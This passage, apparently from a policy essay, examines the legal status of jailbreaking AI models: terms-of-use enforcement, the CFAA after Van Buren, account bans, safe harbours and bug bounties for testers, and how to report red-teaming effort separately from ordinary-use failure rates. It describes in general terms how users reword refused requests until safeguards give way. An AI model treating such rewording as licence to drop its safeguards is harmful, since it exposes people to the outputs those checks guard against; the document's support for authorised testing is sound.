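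These terms may have little force outside the developer's own service. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, observed that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach, and that developers had enforced their terms only through suspensions. They doubted that such suits would succeed, partly because copyright probably doesn't protect most model outputs or the models' weights. Searching for jailbreaks is therefore not clearly unlawful just because it breaches the terms, though a developer can end the search by banning the user.

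The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, penalises anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a system in a way its terms forbade could violate the law, depending on which court heard the case. The Supreme Court narrowed the law a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who took money to search a police database. The court asked whether the "gates" to the information were up or down. The officer was allowed into the database, so using it for a forbidden purpose did not violate the law.

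Albert and colleagues tried to apply this test to chatbots, using the term "direct prompt injection" for attacks that include jailbreaks. Someone who breaks through a login to reach a model has clearly gone through a closed gate. An ordinary user's position is uncertain, because parts of the ruling describe the offence as entering an off-limits area of a computer, and other parts describe it as obtaining information located there. A jailbreaker who types into the normal chat window enters no new area but may obtain information that the operator had put off limits. Albert and colleagues consider both readings plausible. They think the act's provision on damage to computers is unlikely to apply when a prompt only retrieves information.

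Kilovaty takes the stricter view that content restrictions are gates made of code, and that deliberately getting past them is unauthorised access. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input and reaches records that the software should have protected. The comparison fits safety classifiers better than safety training. Kilovaty calls the restrictions "hard-coded", but a refusal from the model itself is a learned tendency, and the same request may succeed on the tenth attempt, so it is difficult to say whether the gate is up or down. Kilovaty acknowledges that courts may have to decide whether a safeguard is a real barrier or only a "speed bump", and suggests that the law might do better to focus on the user's state of mind and the content produced.

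An account ban could change a user's legal position more than a refusal does. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in a 2016 case involving Facebook, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when the platform's users have agreed to that access. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes Amazon's more recent objection to a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. In March 2026 a judge found that Amazon was likely to win its CFAA claim and granted a preliminary injunction, and by May the dispute was before the Ninth Circuit. Neither case involved a jailbreak, but they suggest that a banned user who opens a second account takes a greater legal risk than one who keeps rewording a refused request.

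Good intentions don't remove the legal risk. Albert and colleagues point out that the CFAA's intent requirement concerns whether a person meant to gain access, not why. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers, but it can reverse that policy, and the policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. Its definition of good-faith research also refers to security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a model will produce racist text. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers who probe a model's guardrails may feed it false information, which anti-fraud law could treat as misrepresentation.

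### Safe harbours for testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Attackers might claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Pre-approval keeps out more impostors but also excludes independent hobbyists, who found many of the early jailbreaks. Anyone can appeal, but only after the suspension has interrupted their work.

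Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, later presented legal language that companies could adopt and a standard form for reporting flaws, and proposed a centre to pass reports to every affected developer. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched an industry version for its customers. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action against it, and to grant limited exemptions from their terms. They also promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The protection covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a business that builds a chatbot on another developer's model may not be able to authorise research on the model itself.

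Developers' current policies also grant very specific permission. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, while the company's private biology program pays for universal jailbreaks. The biology program stopped accepting work on GPT-5.5 after July 27, 2026, and continued with GPT-5.6. An invited tester who sent the same prompts to GPT-5.5 on July 27 and July 28 would therefore have been within the program's scope only on the first day.

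A tester may also need permission from two parties. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on a system with its owner's authorisation, subject to conditions. A client can therefore authorise a tester to attack its network with Claude's help, but Claude's safeguards may still block the request because they have no access to the contract. If the tester rewords the request until it works, Anthropic has not necessarily permitted the jailbreak, even though the client has permitted the attack on its network.

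New laws may make such refusals more common. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the security research group Disclose.io, examined ten measures, four of them enacted, in seven US states. The measures require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, in most cases including cyberattacks, and none has a safe harbour for authorised researchers who use a model. Disclose.io infers that developers will have another reason to refuse ambiguous security requests. Connecticut's law comes closest to dealing with the problem, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation. An authorised test is therefore not among the risks a developer must plan for, but the developer can still treat the tester as an attacker.

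Jailbreaking is better defined by its method than by whether the person has permission, because permission can change while the person keeps doing the same thing. A person jailbreaks an AI system by revising inputs in response to its replies, in order to get something it is set up to refuse. This definition includes the nurse, the bounty hunter and the Hacc-Man player, and calling someone a jailbreaker under it does not by itself accuse them of wrongdoing. Permission is still the right basis for deciding whom to ban, sue or pay.

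### Reporting the results

Effort may be an unreliable way to distinguish jailbreaking from ordinary use, but researchers need to know it to interpret their results. Suppose two assistants each have 10 million ordinary conversations a day. The first gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 10,000, and an expert needs 40 hours to jailbreak it. The second gives a harmful answer in one conversation in a million, but the expert needs only ten minutes. Ordinary users would receive 1,000 harmful answers a day from the first and ten from the second, yet an attacker would choose the second. A single safety score would not be enough for both a school, which needs to know how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, and a counter-terrorism agency, which needs to know how much effort a jailbreak takes.

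Developers and researchers should therefore publish the two kinds of result separately.

| | Long adversarial search | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can somebody make the model do? | How often does the model go wrong for its usual users? |
| What to test | Specific harmful goals, with a stated standard for success | A representative sample of real conversations |
| Effort to report | Number of people, their skill and access, hours and attempts, including failures | Number of conversations, and how many included a reworded request after a refusal |
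| Main result | Time to first success, or the share of goals reached within a given number of attempts | Share of conversations with a harmful answer, and the false positive rate |

CNAS gives the number of hours and attempts when it cites Anthropic's January 2026 tests, so readers can weigh the result that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The result would be more useful if CNAS also gave the number of testers and their skill level.

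The outcome of a long search is the worst that particular people found in the time they had, although people often call it the model's worst case. Someone with more time, better tools or another idea might find something worse. Reports should also say whether the searchers started from copied prompts and whether the developer's account monitoring was on, because either can change the length of a search from days to minutes, or from minutes to days.
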